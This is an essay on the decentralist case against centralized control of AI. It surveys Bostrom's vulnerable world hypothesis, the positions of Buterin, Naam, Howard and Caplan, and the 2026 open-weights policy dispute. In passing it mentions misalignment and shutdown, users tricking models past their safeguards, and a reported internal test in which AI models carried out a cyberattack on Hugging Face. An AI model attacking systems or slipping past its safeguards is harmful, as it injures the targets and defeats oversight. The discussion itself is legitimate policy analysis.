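# The Decentralist Case Against Centralized Control of AI

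## The argument for central control that decentralists are answering

Under centralized control of artificial intelligence, a small number of bodies decide who may build, use or inspect powerful AI, and can enforce the decision. People worried about the dangers of AI have proposed a single licensed developer, a world body with power to monitor and stop AI projects, or, at the most extreme, monitoring of everybody. Decentralists hold that such control is more dangerous than distributing AI widely. They include libertarians, advocates of open-source software and a group that wants to speed up defensive technology, and their wider politics differ a good deal. Many of them take the dangers of AI seriously but reject this remedy, so their case is easiest to understand alongside the argument for it. Probably the best-known form of that argument is Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*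 (2019).

### The urn and the black ball

Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (moderately harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. He attributes the fact that humanity has not yet drawn one to luck, and a ball cannot be put back because a technology cannot be uninvented.

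His example is a nuclear weapon that anyone could make. A real atomic bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Both are very hard to produce, an accident of physics that has helped keep such weapons in the hands of nine states. He imagines that anyone could instead set off a nuclear explosion with some glass, a piece of metal and a battery. A government could ban physics research, but students would guess the secret, employees would leak it and scientists abroad would rediscover it. It could confiscate glass and batteries, though probably only after several cities had been destroyed. In the outcome he calls optimistic, society survives without electricity or glass, under informant networks and on-the-spot executions, while in the pessimistic one, order collapses.

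Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis holds that if technological development continues, humanity will at some point attain capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless it sufficiently leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world GDP that lasts over a decade. The semi-anarchic default condition is roughly the present state of the world, and it has three features. States cannot watch and intercept people well enough to make it virtually impossible for a small group to do something that more than 99 per cent of people strongly oppose. There is no reliable way to solve global coordination problems when vital security interests are at stake. Human motives also vary so widely that some people, the "apocalyptic residual",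 would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves.

He distinguishes four kinds of vulnerability, and they call for different cures.

| Type | How devastation comes about | Illustration | What might stabilize the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type-1 | Mass destruction becomes so easy that the apocalyptic residual carries it out | "Easy nukes" | Preventive policing in every state, including states that would rather not |
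| Type-2a | A few powerful actors have the means of destruction and strong incentives to use them | A Cold War in which whoever struck first would survive | Global governance |
| Type-2b | A great many actors each gain from a slightly damaging act, and the damage adds up | Global warming several times worse than the real one | Global governance, with heavier policing in some cases |
| Type-0 | A technology carries a hidden risk that even well-coordinated people overlook | A physics experiment that converts the planet into strange matter | More caution by whoever gets there first |

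Bostrom finds two of the general possible solutions weak. Halting technological development altogether would require invention to cease almost everywhere, which he considers a catastrophe in itself. Changing people's motives does little against a Type-1 threat, partly because nobody knows beforehand whether a given black ball would take a million willing destroyers, a thousand, or one to bring civilization down. He treats each order of magnitude as about equally likely. Halving the number of such people lowers it by only about 0.3 orders of magnitude. If the uncertainty spans three to six orders, the risk falls by 5 to 10 per cent, the range he gives.

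That leaves preventive policing reliable enough to stop any individual or small group, and global governance strong enough to hold states to agreements they have strong incentives to break. Bostrom thinks that together these would stabilize most vulnerabilities and let research go on safely. He also recommends slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, has since developed that idea into his own programme in reply to the case for surveillance. Bostrom doubts that it can be enough by itself, because in some fields destruction may keep its advantage over protection however far technology advances. Much of the later dispute is about whether AI, or what AI makes possible, is such a field.

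### The High-tech Panopticon

Bostrom illustrates what preventive policing might involve with a "High-tech Panopticon", named after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which one unseen guard could watch every inmate. He deliberately gives its parts Orwellian names. Everybody wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. It continuously uploads encrypted video and sound, and AI classifies what the wearer's hands are doing and what objects are nearby. When something looks suspicious, the feed goes to a "patriot monitoring station", where a "freedom officer" can question the wearer through the tag or send an inspector, a police unit or a drone. Citizens may take the tag off only where other sensors cover them. The system blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces until they are needed for an investigation, and both software and people watch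 the officers.

He estimates that if monitoring one person for a year came to cost about 140 US dollars, monitoring the whole world population would take less than 1 per cent of world GDP, and the savings on crime, courts and prisons might more than pay for it. He does not work out what such a tag would cost at the time of writing, so the figure is only the price at which monitoring everyone would become affordable.

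The argument depends more on timing than on cost. A surveillance system of this reach would take many years to build, while a dangerous discovery could become public with hours or days of warning. A society that waits for such a discovery before building the system may therefore act too late. One answer is to build the system early and leave it mostly unused. Bostrom concedes that even this creates a danger, which he calls "turnkey totalitarianism", because someone with worse intentions may put the existing system to full use.

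His other warnings resemble those of decentralists. Better tools of social control could protect despots from rebellion, or let an intolerant majority reach into every part of life. A world government would be a single point of failure, because a pernicious ideology or special interest that captured it might never permit the experiments that would reveal a better way. He suggests safeguards, such as requiring several independent parties' permission for the system to run, but leaves open how likely they are to work. He declines to judge whether the benefits outweigh these risks. He also considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

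Under the hypothesis, a single superpower dominant enough to impose stability on everyone else would be sufficient, even if its means were not fully legitimate. Because a hegemon that nobody else can check would meet the argument's requirements as well as a treaty would, the argument predictably alarms people who fear concentrated power.

The economist Robin Hanson also challenged the premise. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he wrote that he had yet to see anyone produce a data series showing that small groups are becoming able to do more damage, whether through guns, germs, planes or hacking. He added that "bad cases make bad law", meaning that policy built around very unlikely extremes tends to go wrong. The missing trend weakens the case for urgency more than the hypothesis itself, which requires only one black ball in the urn and could be true even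 after centuries of reassuring data. But a claim that no ordinary record could disconfirm is an awkward basis for a permanent and very costly institution.

### Why AI looks like a candidate

Bostrom mentions AI as one of several fields that might yield a black ball. People who want central control of AI usually have two dangers in mind.

One worry is misuse by many actors, which resembles the Type-1 case. It is greatest for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. Weights are the numerical parameters that training produces and that determine a model's behaviour. "Open weight" is a narrower term than "open source", since developers often publish the weights but withhold the training data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none supplied the information about data that the Open Source Initiative's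 definition requires. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) write that developers cannot recall weights after release, and that users can remove the built-in safeguards through further training at little cost. They report broad consensus that future models will probably give significant help to motivated people of average expertise, with tasks from creating new pathogens to automating cyberattacks. They acknowledge that nobody had seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models by July 2025, but they don't consider this evidence of safety and think that waiting for clear harm could be a serious mistake.

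The other danger is misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims that its developers or users did not intend. It can happen without anyone intending harm, so screening customers does not prevent it. In a footnote, Bostrom classes a version of this as a Type-2a vulnerability. In a race to build superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), the leading developer may have to choose between launching a system before it is safe and losing the lead to a rival willing to take more risk. Developers can therefore keep racing even when all of them see the danger.

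Misuse is a reason to restrict who can get a capable model, while misalignment is a reason to restrict who trains one and to keep a way of switching it off. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, explain why the controls against misalignment are feasible at present. Developers have usually trained large models in big data centres, which are easy to detect and belong to few owners. Even an open-weight model needs specialised chips to run at scale, typically in such centres, so a government has somewhere to intervene. Several startups are trying to train and run models over the ordinary internet on volunteers' computers, with no central coordinator. If they succeed, there may be no obvious place to shut a model down.

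### Four things the word "centralized" runs together

Arguments about centralization often go astray because the word covers building, use, inspection and enforcement at once.

A single licensed developer would control who builds AI. American export rules already impose a milder form of this control by restricting Chinese companies' access to advanced chips. According to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, the US Commerce Department has tightened its rules on data centres that rent computing capacity to Chinese firms, and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI has reportedly delayed releases as a result.

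The company that makes a closed model controls who uses it. It keeps the weights, sells access, and may choose not to release a model. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, notes that leading closed labs sometimes withhold their most capable systems for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. A ban on open weights would extend that control to every model. According to Mozilla, Washington debated such a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

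The power to inspect AI models is separate from enforcement, which includes the authority to forbid them. An institute can test a model and publish its findings without being able to forbid it. Britain set up its AI Security Institute to evaluate advanced models, but when Özcan and colleagues wrote in 2025, the country had no framework aimed at open-weight AI. The European Union's AI Act sets binding requirements for developers, though the code of practice that helps them comply is voluntary.

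Writers combine these positions, so they don't divide neatly into centralizers and decentralists. Özcan and colleagues want strong evaluators but also want open releases to continue for models that pass a rigorous risk assessment. Stanley (2025), in *Open vs. Closed* for the American Civil Liberties Union, wants both the building and the inspection of AI spread widely. He argues that outsiders can test an open model for censorship or hidden security traps and can sometimes repair it, as the search company Perplexity tried to do when it retrained the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 to remove state censorship. Yet he also asks policymakers to support open research, so he doesn't oppose all government involvement. Kryś and colleagues take no side on decentralized AI overall. They worry that it would weaken the power to shut systems down, but they list relief from concentrated power among its benefits.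 Even Bostrom, in discussing biology, proposes that a few closely monitored providers sell DNA synthesis as a service, which would centralize use of the machines but leave most biological research where it is.

### How concentrated AI is in late 2026

A frontier developer is a company or state project that builds the most capable models of its time. On a strict count there are about four, and Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta are all American. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, as reported by Tom's Hardware, with 65 points. The other three also rank ahead of the best Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scores 47. A looser count of ten adds xAI, the French company Mistral, and the Chinese companies Moonshot, Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba.

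Spending projections also support this argument. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projects that capital spending by the hyperscalers, the largest cloud computing companies, will reach $770 billion in 2026 and more than $1 trillion in 2027. Kryś and colleagues expect these firms to stay ahead even if training over the internet improves, because they can adopt any useful technique and own far more chips.

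However, new AI capabilities soon spread beyond the companies that first develop them. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by an average of about four months, or eight points on its composite index of benchmarks. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, its researchers took the strongest open model on the index and found the latest date at which the leading closed model was not significantly better. The lag rises to six months if the open model's estimated score must be strictly higher than the closed model's. An earlier study, covering January 2023 to October 2025, had found a lag of three months. The true gap may be larger than any of these estimates, because open models tend to do worse on private tests that their developers could not tune for, and the index excludes unreleased closed models.

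Later estimates vary around that figure. In September, Mozilla put the lag at about 4.4 months, using a different measure, the length of task a model can complete. On 3 December, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the proprietary frontier and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind. Others interpreted the same Kimi model's position quite differently. PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier* reported that the gap had narrowed again, based largely on finance tests. Tom's Hardware, noting the 18-point gap between Kimi and the leader, thought Chinese models might slip to nine months behind if closed laboratories manage to stop rivals from training on their models' outputs.

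The estimates disagree partly because they use different measures. A lag in days counts the time since closed models passed the mark an open model has just reached, so a sudden jump at the frontier appears in the scores at once but in the lag only later. The nine-month figure is a conditional forecast. Four months is still a fair general figure, and three to six a reasonable range, but the lag varies by field, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a longer one for cybersecurity.

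For supporters of central control, a lag this short means that rules binding only the four leading companies would gain them months, unless the rules also covered open releases, including those from China. Decentralists also have reason to worry, because the strongest open models come from a handful of firms, most of them Chinese, that pay for the training and could stop giving the weights away.

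## The decentralist argument in premises, and who holds which

Bostrom already grants that an oversight authority might turn tyrannical. Decentralists are making a comparison, so they need to show more than that. Their full argument has five premises.

1. An apparatus able to prevent an AI catastrophe is also able to sustain a tyranny.
2. Its operators would probably abuse it, or a faction, an industry or a foreign state would capture it.
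3. Nobody could undo the result.
4. Many rival developers and open models would catch dangerous AI at least as well as a single approved developer.
5. Distributed defence is good enough to manage without the apparatus.

Tyranny, capture and permanence make up the cost of control, while rival checks and distributed defence determine how much safety control would buy. Let c be the extra probability of a lasting tyranny that control brings, and T the harm such a tyranny would do. Let p be the probability of an AI catastrophe without control, q the probability with it, and X the harm of the catastrophe. Control is the worse choice, in expected harm, when

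c × T > (p − q) × X

Suppose, for illustration, that control would cut the chance of catastrophe from 10 per cent to 4 per cent, and that a lasting tyranny is half as bad as the catastrophe. Control is then worse only if it adds more than 12 percentage points to the chance of tyranny. If distributed defence worked almost as well as control, so that the chance of catastrophe differed by only half a point, the threshold would fall to one percentage point. The more confident someone is in distributed defence, the less added risk of tyranny they need to expect in order to reject control. Decentralists differ mainly in whether they rely on confidence in distributed defence or on fear of tyranny.

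### Buterin accepts the risk of extinction

Vitalik Buterin agrees with the pessimists about the danger. BeInCrypto, a cryptocurrency news site, quotes his 2023 statement that AI gone wrong "could literally cause human extinction". In January 2025 he thought artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most mental work, was probably three years away, and superintelligence three years after that. He concluded that accelerating good technology was not enough and that "we also have to slow down the bad".

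Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, summarises Buterin's 2023 essay in his newsletter, *Import AI 351* (Clark, 2023). By his account, Buterin wants a more democratic world that does not treat centralization as the default answer, rather than accelerating everything or banning development and moving to a world government. A Chinese translation of Buterin's follow-up essay, *去中心化和民主的差异性防御加速(d/acc)在一年后怎么样了?* (Buterin, 2025), sets out both of his fears, that badly built superintelligence could irreversibly disempower humanity and that a small elite could decide right and wrong for everyone.

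His d/acc programme, which speeds up technologies that favour defence and spread power, therefore rests on a conditional version of the fifth premise, that distributed defence is good enough if protective technology gets a head start and the most dangerous technology slows down. This is easier to believe than the unconditional version, but it requires someone to enforce the slowdown. He has discussed a temporary worldwide cut in computing power, and according to Bitcoinist, he thinks it would require real cooperation instead of trust in one dominant power. If only a dominant power could enforce such a cut, his version would be seriously weakened.

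### Naam and the printing press

Ramez Naam is a computer scientist, investor and science-fiction author who advocates "plural AI", meaning wide access to many competing models. He was born in Egypt under a dictatorship and grew up with family stories of a government that routinely lied to its citizens. In *Plural AI*, an interview published in November 2026, Naam groups AI with the printing press, the internet and the mobile phone rather than with nuclear weapons.

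This classification greatly affects how much people lose when a technology is restricted. Bostrom's imaginary "easy nukes" can only destroy, so a ban on them sacrifices little of value in itself. Most people use a printing press for ordinary purposes, so a ruler who restricts it takes something valuable from all of them to stop a few. Naam describes AI as the second kind of tool, one that extends people's ability to learn and solve problems.

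Naam supports the comparison with a papal order of 1501. Pope Alexander VI acknowledged that printing could circulate useful books, but warned that it could also spread serious evils and concluded that full control of the presses was necessary. Naam comments that the pope was right to fear for his own institution, but not for the world. Martin Luther soon used the press to spread his theses across Germany. The story is good evidence that rulers call a technology dangerous when it endangers them. It's weaker evidence that any particular warning is self-serving, because an engineered pathogen or an AI that resists shutdown would threaten ordinary people as much as their rulers.

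Naam is less absolute about openness than his slogan suggests. He says competition among several closed developers is already much safer than a single laboratory, and he treats open weights as a further gain. He would like developers to use their AIs to check one another's. On cybersecurity, he expects defence to win in the long term but thinks intrusions will get worse first, because attackers adapt faster. He also notes that many current attacks come from people who trick closed commercial models into ignoring their safeguards, so closing the weights would not stop these attacks.

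In a separate post, Naam contrasts the plural world with a "singleton", a single extremely powerful AI built by the most trustworthy people, who were also the first to succeed. He writes that the fear of runaway AI comes largely from thought experiments, while more than a century of history supports the fear of concentrated power. He therefore puts the burden of proof on opponents of the plural world, which he thinks people should prefer unless there is extremely strong evidence against it. One reader replied that diversity isn't automatically good, giving the example of a diversity of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. The reply is fair, and it means the dispute still depends on what sort of technology AI is. Past technologies can't settle that question, because AI could be a black ball even if none of them was, and a single one would be enough to cause a catastrophe.

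Naam says he would change his mind if he came to believe that an AI model "by itself could pose a material extinction risk". This makes his view testable in principle, which is more than many participants offer. But "by itself" makes the condition narrow. A model that helped a small group build a pathogen would not obviously meet it, although such misuse is a main reason people give for restricting open weights. Buterin already believes something close to what would change Naam's mind, and he still doesn't support centralized control. So the two men reach similar policies while disagreeing about the most important fact, the extinction risk from AI itself.

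### Howard and the open-source case

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the machine-learning teaching group fast.ai, uses all five premises in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023). It is a reply to a 2023 white paper that proposed safety standards for the most capable models and possibly licences to develop them. Many of the white paper's authors had connections to OpenAI, Google or organisations funded by those companies' investors. Howard's argument is as follows.

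Nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose model will never cause harm, just as nobody can guarantee it of a computer or a pen. A regulator who insists on a guarantee must therefore deny the public access to the model itself and allow only a restricted service, such as ChatGPT. The companies that hold the model keep its full power, including the ability to modify it and use it to build better ones.

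Howard then considers two futures. If AI stops short of overwhelming power, licensing is unnecessary and perhaps gives some companies a protected market, but society can live with that. If AI becomes the most powerful technology in history, the few with full access could become stronger than any state. A licensing board that decides who builds it would be "potentially the most powerful group in the world". People who want power would seek jobs on the board or in the companies, and others would steal the weights. He doubts that anyone could reverse this, and compares it with leaded petrol, a bad solution that lasted for decades because some people profited from it.

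He would instead open the models and regulate their uses. He argues that most people are not malicious and that experts across society would find more threats than a handful of employees at one company. He would require people to disclose when they connect AI to sensitive infrastructure, and he would harden the places where AI could do physical damage. If benchtop DNA printers could produce a dangerous pathogen, for example, securing them would be a big job, but a smaller and less invasive one than restricting all the world's computers.

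Howard claims both that control would fail and that it would create an oppressive elite. Both could be true, since a licensing system might keep ordinary people out while rich companies, governments and thieves got in, which is the outcome he predicts. But his argument that control would fail has weakened. He thought that any sizeable corporation could afford its own model, with GPT-4 costing perhaps $100 million to train, and that volunteers could pool their gaming computers. According to The Indian Express' *Why Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta want the US to support open-weight AI*, training an advanced model can now cost billions of dollars. Since runs of that size have usually taken place in the easily detected data centres that Kryś and colleagues describe, regulators could reach most frontier training without watching home computers. Higher costs also widen the gap Howard feared between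 the few and everyone else, which makes the abuse of control more worrying.

He also wrote that developing a model cannot be harmful, because a model does nothing until someone uses it. In July 2026, OpenAI's models carried out a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, while OpenAI was testing them internally. The attack did not require a public release. Howard's follow-up, *What policy makers need to know about AI* (2024), partly anticipates this problem by distinguishing release, which means giving others the weights, from deployment, which can happen inside the company that trained the model. By those definitions the test was a deployment, so a rule about deployment could cover it. But a regulator would then need to inspect what developers do in private, which is much closer to supervising development than the 2023 essay allowed.

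Howard's advice not to hurry relied on an estimate by two forecasters that transformative artificial general intelligence had less than a 1 per cent chance of arriving by 2043. In January 2025, Buterin guessed that it was about three years away. These timelines account for much of the difference between their versions of the argument, because someone who expects decades can let distributed defences grow at their own pace, while someone who expects a few years also has to ask for a slowdown.

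### Libertarians and accelerationists

Libertarians tend to emphasise the harms of control. The economist Bryan Caplan wrote an essay on how totalitarian rule might last, and the investor Peter Thiel has lectured on the Antichrist and world government. Howard also found libertarian readers, though he writes about openness and the Enlightenment rather than small government. *Jeremy Howard on AI Safety and the Age of Disenlightenment* (2023), a post on the widely read economics blog Marginal Revolution, reproduced his summary with the comment "let us not forget these basic truths".

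Effective accelerationists (e/acc) want technology to advance as fast as possible. Guillaume Verdon, the founder of the company Extropic, is their best-known spokesman. In *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* (2026), from the venture-capital firm a16z, he and Buterin debated whether anyone can or should steer AI progress. Marc Andreessen, who co-founded a16z, shares much of the e/acc outlook. In an essay for the firm, he predicts that AI will dramatically speed up productivity growth, create new industries, raise wages and help scientists make discoveries.

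Someone with these expectations would consider even an honest oversight authority a mistake, because each year of delay would deprive people of growth and medicine. This version of the argument needs no premise about tyranny or capture, but it therefore relies heavily on the claim that catastrophe is unlikely or that society can cope with it, since lost growth matters little compared with a substantial chance of extinction.

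| Version | Fear of lasting tyranny | Rival developers as a check | Distributed defence | What would damage it most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buterin | Essential | Helpful | Needed, along with a slowdown | Proof that only a hegemon could enforce the slowdown |
| Naam | Essential | Essential | Needed in the long term | A model that could threaten extinction by itself |
| Howard | Essential | Essential | Needed, with rules on use | Serious harm before release, or very little time |
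| Andreessen | Optional | Helpful | Essential unless the danger is small | A substantial risk of catastrophe |

### Kimi K3 and the open-weights letter

In July 2026 these arguments became part of a dispute over American policy. Moonshot released the open-weight model Kimi K3, which approached the performance of the best American models at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). American rivals accused Chinese developers of distillation, or training one model on the outputs of another. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the government would look into theft of American intellectual property and could impose sanctions, as reported in Formosa Deportiva's *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta warn against premature restrictions of open-weight models*.

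More than 200 startups wrote to the administration on 22 July to oppose an outright ban. Two days later 25 companies and groups, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and IBM, published a second letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). They argue that open weights make AI cheaper, keep customers from depending on one supplier and spread the gains beyond a few companies. They concede that nobody can recall released weights and that modified versions are hard to trace. They reply that closed models can also fail or be breached in ways outsiders cannot detect, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. They add that attackers will use advanced AI, so defenders need comparable models.

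The letter does not mention tyranny. Its signatories need to accept only the premises about rival checks and distributed defence, along with ordinary economics, which probably helps explain how so many companies could sign it.

The leading closed developers, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, did not sign the letter at first. The National's *Nvidia, Microsoft and IBM among companies endorsing open AI models* (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was glad to see the letter and wanted America to win in both open and proprietary models. Elon Musk gave it his full support without signing. OpenAI and Google signed that weekend and Musk's company SpaceX signed later, but Anthropic did not. The list had more than 270 names by 3 August.

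Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explained why on 27 July. In the company's statement, Anthropic says it has never advocated a ban on open-weight models and calls those without dangerous capabilities a public good. Amodei asks instead for tighter controls on chips going to China, a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He agrees with the signatories about access, competition and customer control, but disagrees that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thinks the opposite is at least as likely. In biology, for example, he says a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials, while defence would take years even in the best case.

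The two sides are closer than the publicity suggested. Both want targeted legal measures against unlawful distillation, and neither asks for a ban. They differ over when a government should act. The signatories want protections that respond to "real and demonstrated harms", whereas Amodei wants tests before release. Since nobody can withdraw published weights, a government that acts only after harm will be too late to withhold the model that caused it. But a government that can hold back any model that fails a test has power over who may build and publish, and Amodei says that testing would have to be global to work. Capture is therefore a concern for his proposal even though he isn't proposing a single licensed developer.

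Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, describes a third letter from that same week, in which 1,324 employees of frontier companies asked the American government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Amodei signed it, as did Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist at OpenAI, which had just signed the open-weights letter. The two requests are compatible, since one concerns who may have existing models and the other how fast frontier AI advances. Buterin's position combines much the same concerns.

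### Who stood to gain

Both sides had financial interests. Nvidia sells the chips that run open models, and Microsoft rents out computing capacity to run them. Huxiu's *微软等25家机构联名公开信支持开放权重AI模型* (2026), a Chinese commentary, notes that many American startups would have to buy from expensive closed suppliers if Washington cut off cheap Chinese models. It also found some double counting among the first 25 signatories, because the investors a16z and Y Combinator signed separately and so did the American Innovators Network, a lobbying group they set up. Open-source campaigners have an interest as well. Clément Delangue backs The ATOM Project, a campaign for American open models that Howard also supports, and is chief executive of Hugging Face, which depends on people sharing models.

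Closed developers had at least as much at stake. OpenAI and Anthropic were each worth nearly $1 trillion and were preparing to go public. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, was among those who accused Anthropic of using safety to defend its business. Amodei acknowledged that a ban would protect American developers from competition, but said this had never been his goal. His preferred measures might also hold back some of his rivals. The law firm Mishcon de Reya found his industry's complaint about distillation hard to understand, because the same industry has been sued over training on allegedly pirated books.

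None of this shows which side is right. A stake in the outcome is a good reason to check someone's claims, particularly when only they hold the evidence. If a closed developer reports that its unreleased model could help to make a biological weapon, outsiders partly depend on its word, so its incentives matter. The same caution applies to Hugging Face's account of the July attack. Yacine Jernite, its head of machine learning, said that Anthropic's Fable 5 had failed to help because the model's safeguards could not tell that Hugging Face was defending itself, and that a Chinese open model, GLM 5.2, then helped to contain the attack very quickly. Hugging Face benefits when people believe this, but other defenders can test it by giving both models the same logs. The letter's concession about released weights, which Amodei also makes, is equally true whichever company profits from it.

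## How a control apparatus could become a lasting tyranny

An oversight authority could become dangerous even under its lawful holders, who may grow ambitious or sincerely conclude that one more power would keep everybody safe. Decentralists hold that even then, an apparatus able to prevent an AI catastrophe could also sustain a tyranny that nobody could undo. Vitalik Buterin has written about how AI would extend a ruler's reach, and the economist Bryan Caplan about what makes a tyranny last. Their accounts partly conflict, because Caplan doubts that better surveillance would prolong a tyranny.

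### Distance, attention and willing hands

In *My techno-optimism* (2023), Buterin starts from a Chinese proverb, "the sky is high, the emperor is far away". A ruler has limited attention and cannot be everywhere in a large empire, so he delegates to local agents, who carry out his orders in their own way. People therefore keep some practical freedom even under a despot. Buterin grants that local bosses can steal and oppress where no central power enforces the law, but the limits on a ruler's reach also limit the harm that a bad central government can do.

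Modern transport had already made distance less of an obstacle by the twentieth century, which he thinks partly explains the totalitarian empires of the 1940s. He expects automated information-gathering to make limited attention less of an obstacle too. Governments can already let a protest go ahead, identify the participants afterwards and pursue them quietly. He notes that OpenAI served over 100 million customers with 500 employees, or about 200,000 customers for each employee. He fears that similar tools would let a political elite of 500, or even a board of five, rule a whole country. The comparison overstates the tools' power, because dissidents, unlike customers, try to evade them. Still, a secret police force spends much of its effort reading messages and deciding which ones matter, and AI models do this well.

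Rulers have also needed other people's cooperation, and some soldiers refuse to fire on a crowd. Buterin credits people in such positions with preventing nuclear wars, letting the Berlin Wall open and saving lives during the Holocaust. He also quotes a writer called 0xAlpha, who says that rulers need to justify a war and that even Hitler had to spend years persuading Germans to fight for more land. A ruler with an army of robots would not need consent or a justification. Buterin concludes that, with no remote place left for opponents to regroup, a totalitarian regime might keep control of the world forever.

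An authority that polices dangerous AI has an obvious use for automated monitoring, so it could well free the people who run it from the limit on attention. It has much less use for a robot army, which a government might build for military reasons whether or not anybody regulates AI.

### Why earlier totalitarian states ended

In "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), Caplan concludes that the main totalitarian governments were short-lived more because of luck than because such governments are bound to be brief. By totalitarian he means a government that tries to remake human behaviour, typically through an all-embracing ideology, a ruling party, police terror and control of the economy.

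Nazi rule ended only because Germany lost a war, and Hitler's generals had favoured a less aggressive policy. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, and their regimes ran into trouble afterwards. Nikita Khrushchev kept the Soviet system but killed far fewer people and let the party admit that Stalin had been a tyrant, which demoralised loyal communists. His colleagues removed him and stopped public discussion of the party's mistakes. As they aged, though, they ran short of reliable veterans of the Stalin years, and in 1985 the 54-year-old Mikhail Gorbachev took over. His moderate reforms led to larger changes, and by 1991 the Soviet Union had disintegrated. In China, Deng Xiaoping won power after Mao's death in 1976 and moved towards a market economy, though the country remained a dictatorship.

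Caplan argues that these systems fell because new leaders would no longer sacrifice lives and wealth to preserve them, rather than because the systems did not work. Communist rule was very secure while Stalin and Mao were starving millions of people, and reform began when conditions were comparatively good. Many of the new leaders had lost faith because people in freer countries were plainly richer and happier, which the party elite was especially likely to see at first hand. A regime can shield its future leaders by sealing itself off, as North Korea and communist Albania did, but then it stops learning from other countries and may fall so far behind that a stronger neighbour can remove it at little risk.

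A totalitarian world government would not face this dilemma. Its leaders would have no direct evidence of a better way of life, and the regime could stagnate without falling behind anyone. Caplan thinks a handful of equally stagnant blocs, like the three in George Orwell's *1984*, would also be more stable than the regimes of the twentieth century. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan case against world government* makes the libertarian version of the argument, that people harmed by a world government's policies could not move away from them.

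This reading is persuasive but rests on very few cases, as Caplan admits. He counts the linked collapses across the Soviet bloc as basically one observation. He also limits the argument to totalitarian states. Ordinary authoritarian governments have lasted well and are perhaps still the most common kind, partly because many offer enough prosperity that contact with foreigners does them little harm. A dictatorship could therefore be very hard to remove even if it is neither global nor totalitarian.

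Caplan expects surveillance like the two-way "telescreen" of *1984* to help a regime root out dissent, but not to help it last longer. In his account, the Soviet government after Stalin kept the population in fear by jailing a few thousand dissidents a year, and the real threat came from secret sceptics inside the party. He therefore worries more about brain scans that could expose those sceptics, drugs that make people docile, genetic selection for conformity, and life extension for the dictator. If he is right, Bostrom's Panopticon would do less to prolong a tyranny than the global governance that Bostrom pairs with it.

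A totalitarian government would also protect poorly against some disasters. Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade, and people under such regimes are afraid to report trouble because it looks disloyal. These regimes do better with dangers that their leaders take seriously and can meet by brute force, as the speed of the Soviet nuclear weapons programme showed. An AI authority that turned tyrannical might go on enforcing its rules efficiently while missing any danger its leaders did not want to hear about.

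### How AI could preserve a regime's aims

Caplan's list of technologies that might solve the problem of succession leaves out AI, which could solve it more directly. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue in *AGI and Lock-in* that artificial general intelligence would make it technically feasible for an institution to pursue the same aims for millions, perhaps trillions, of years.

Successors reinterpret the written doctrine a leader leaves behind. Computers can copy digital information exactly and repair damaged copies, so a regime could preserve a detailed statement of its values unchanged. AI systems trained on those values could judge how they apply to new situations, and could also do the work of officials, police and soldiers. Instead of raising a loyal new generation every few decades, the regime could run more copies of the same systems and use some of them to check the others.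 It would also need enough power to defeat threats from outside.

Finnveden and his co-authors claim that this is feasible, not that it will happen. The same method could also serve good aims, such as protecting a constitution that guarantees minority rights. In *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, the careers charity 80,000 Hours does not consider permanent totalitarian rule particularly likely, because a regime would face serious technical obstacles and resistance from its citizens and the rest of the world. This argument is weakest for a world government, which would face no resistance from other countries.

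The method also works only if developers can reliably give AI systems the aims they intend. An oversight authority is most needed until developers solve this problem, but during that time the people running it could not trust AI to keep them in power. Once developers solve it, much of the original reason for the apparatus disappears, but the apparatus becomes far more useful for staying in power. The time to dismantle it would therefore come just when the people running it had the most to lose by doing so.

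### Caplan's estimates, and the road to a world state

Caplan estimated the chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within the next 1,000 years and last for 1,000 years or more, though he described his numbers as guesswork.

| Condition | Caplan's probability |
|---|---|
| None beyond what he knew in 2008 | 5% |
| Cheap, accurate genetic screening for personality, with parents free to decide | 3% |
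| The same screening under extensive government regulation | 10% |
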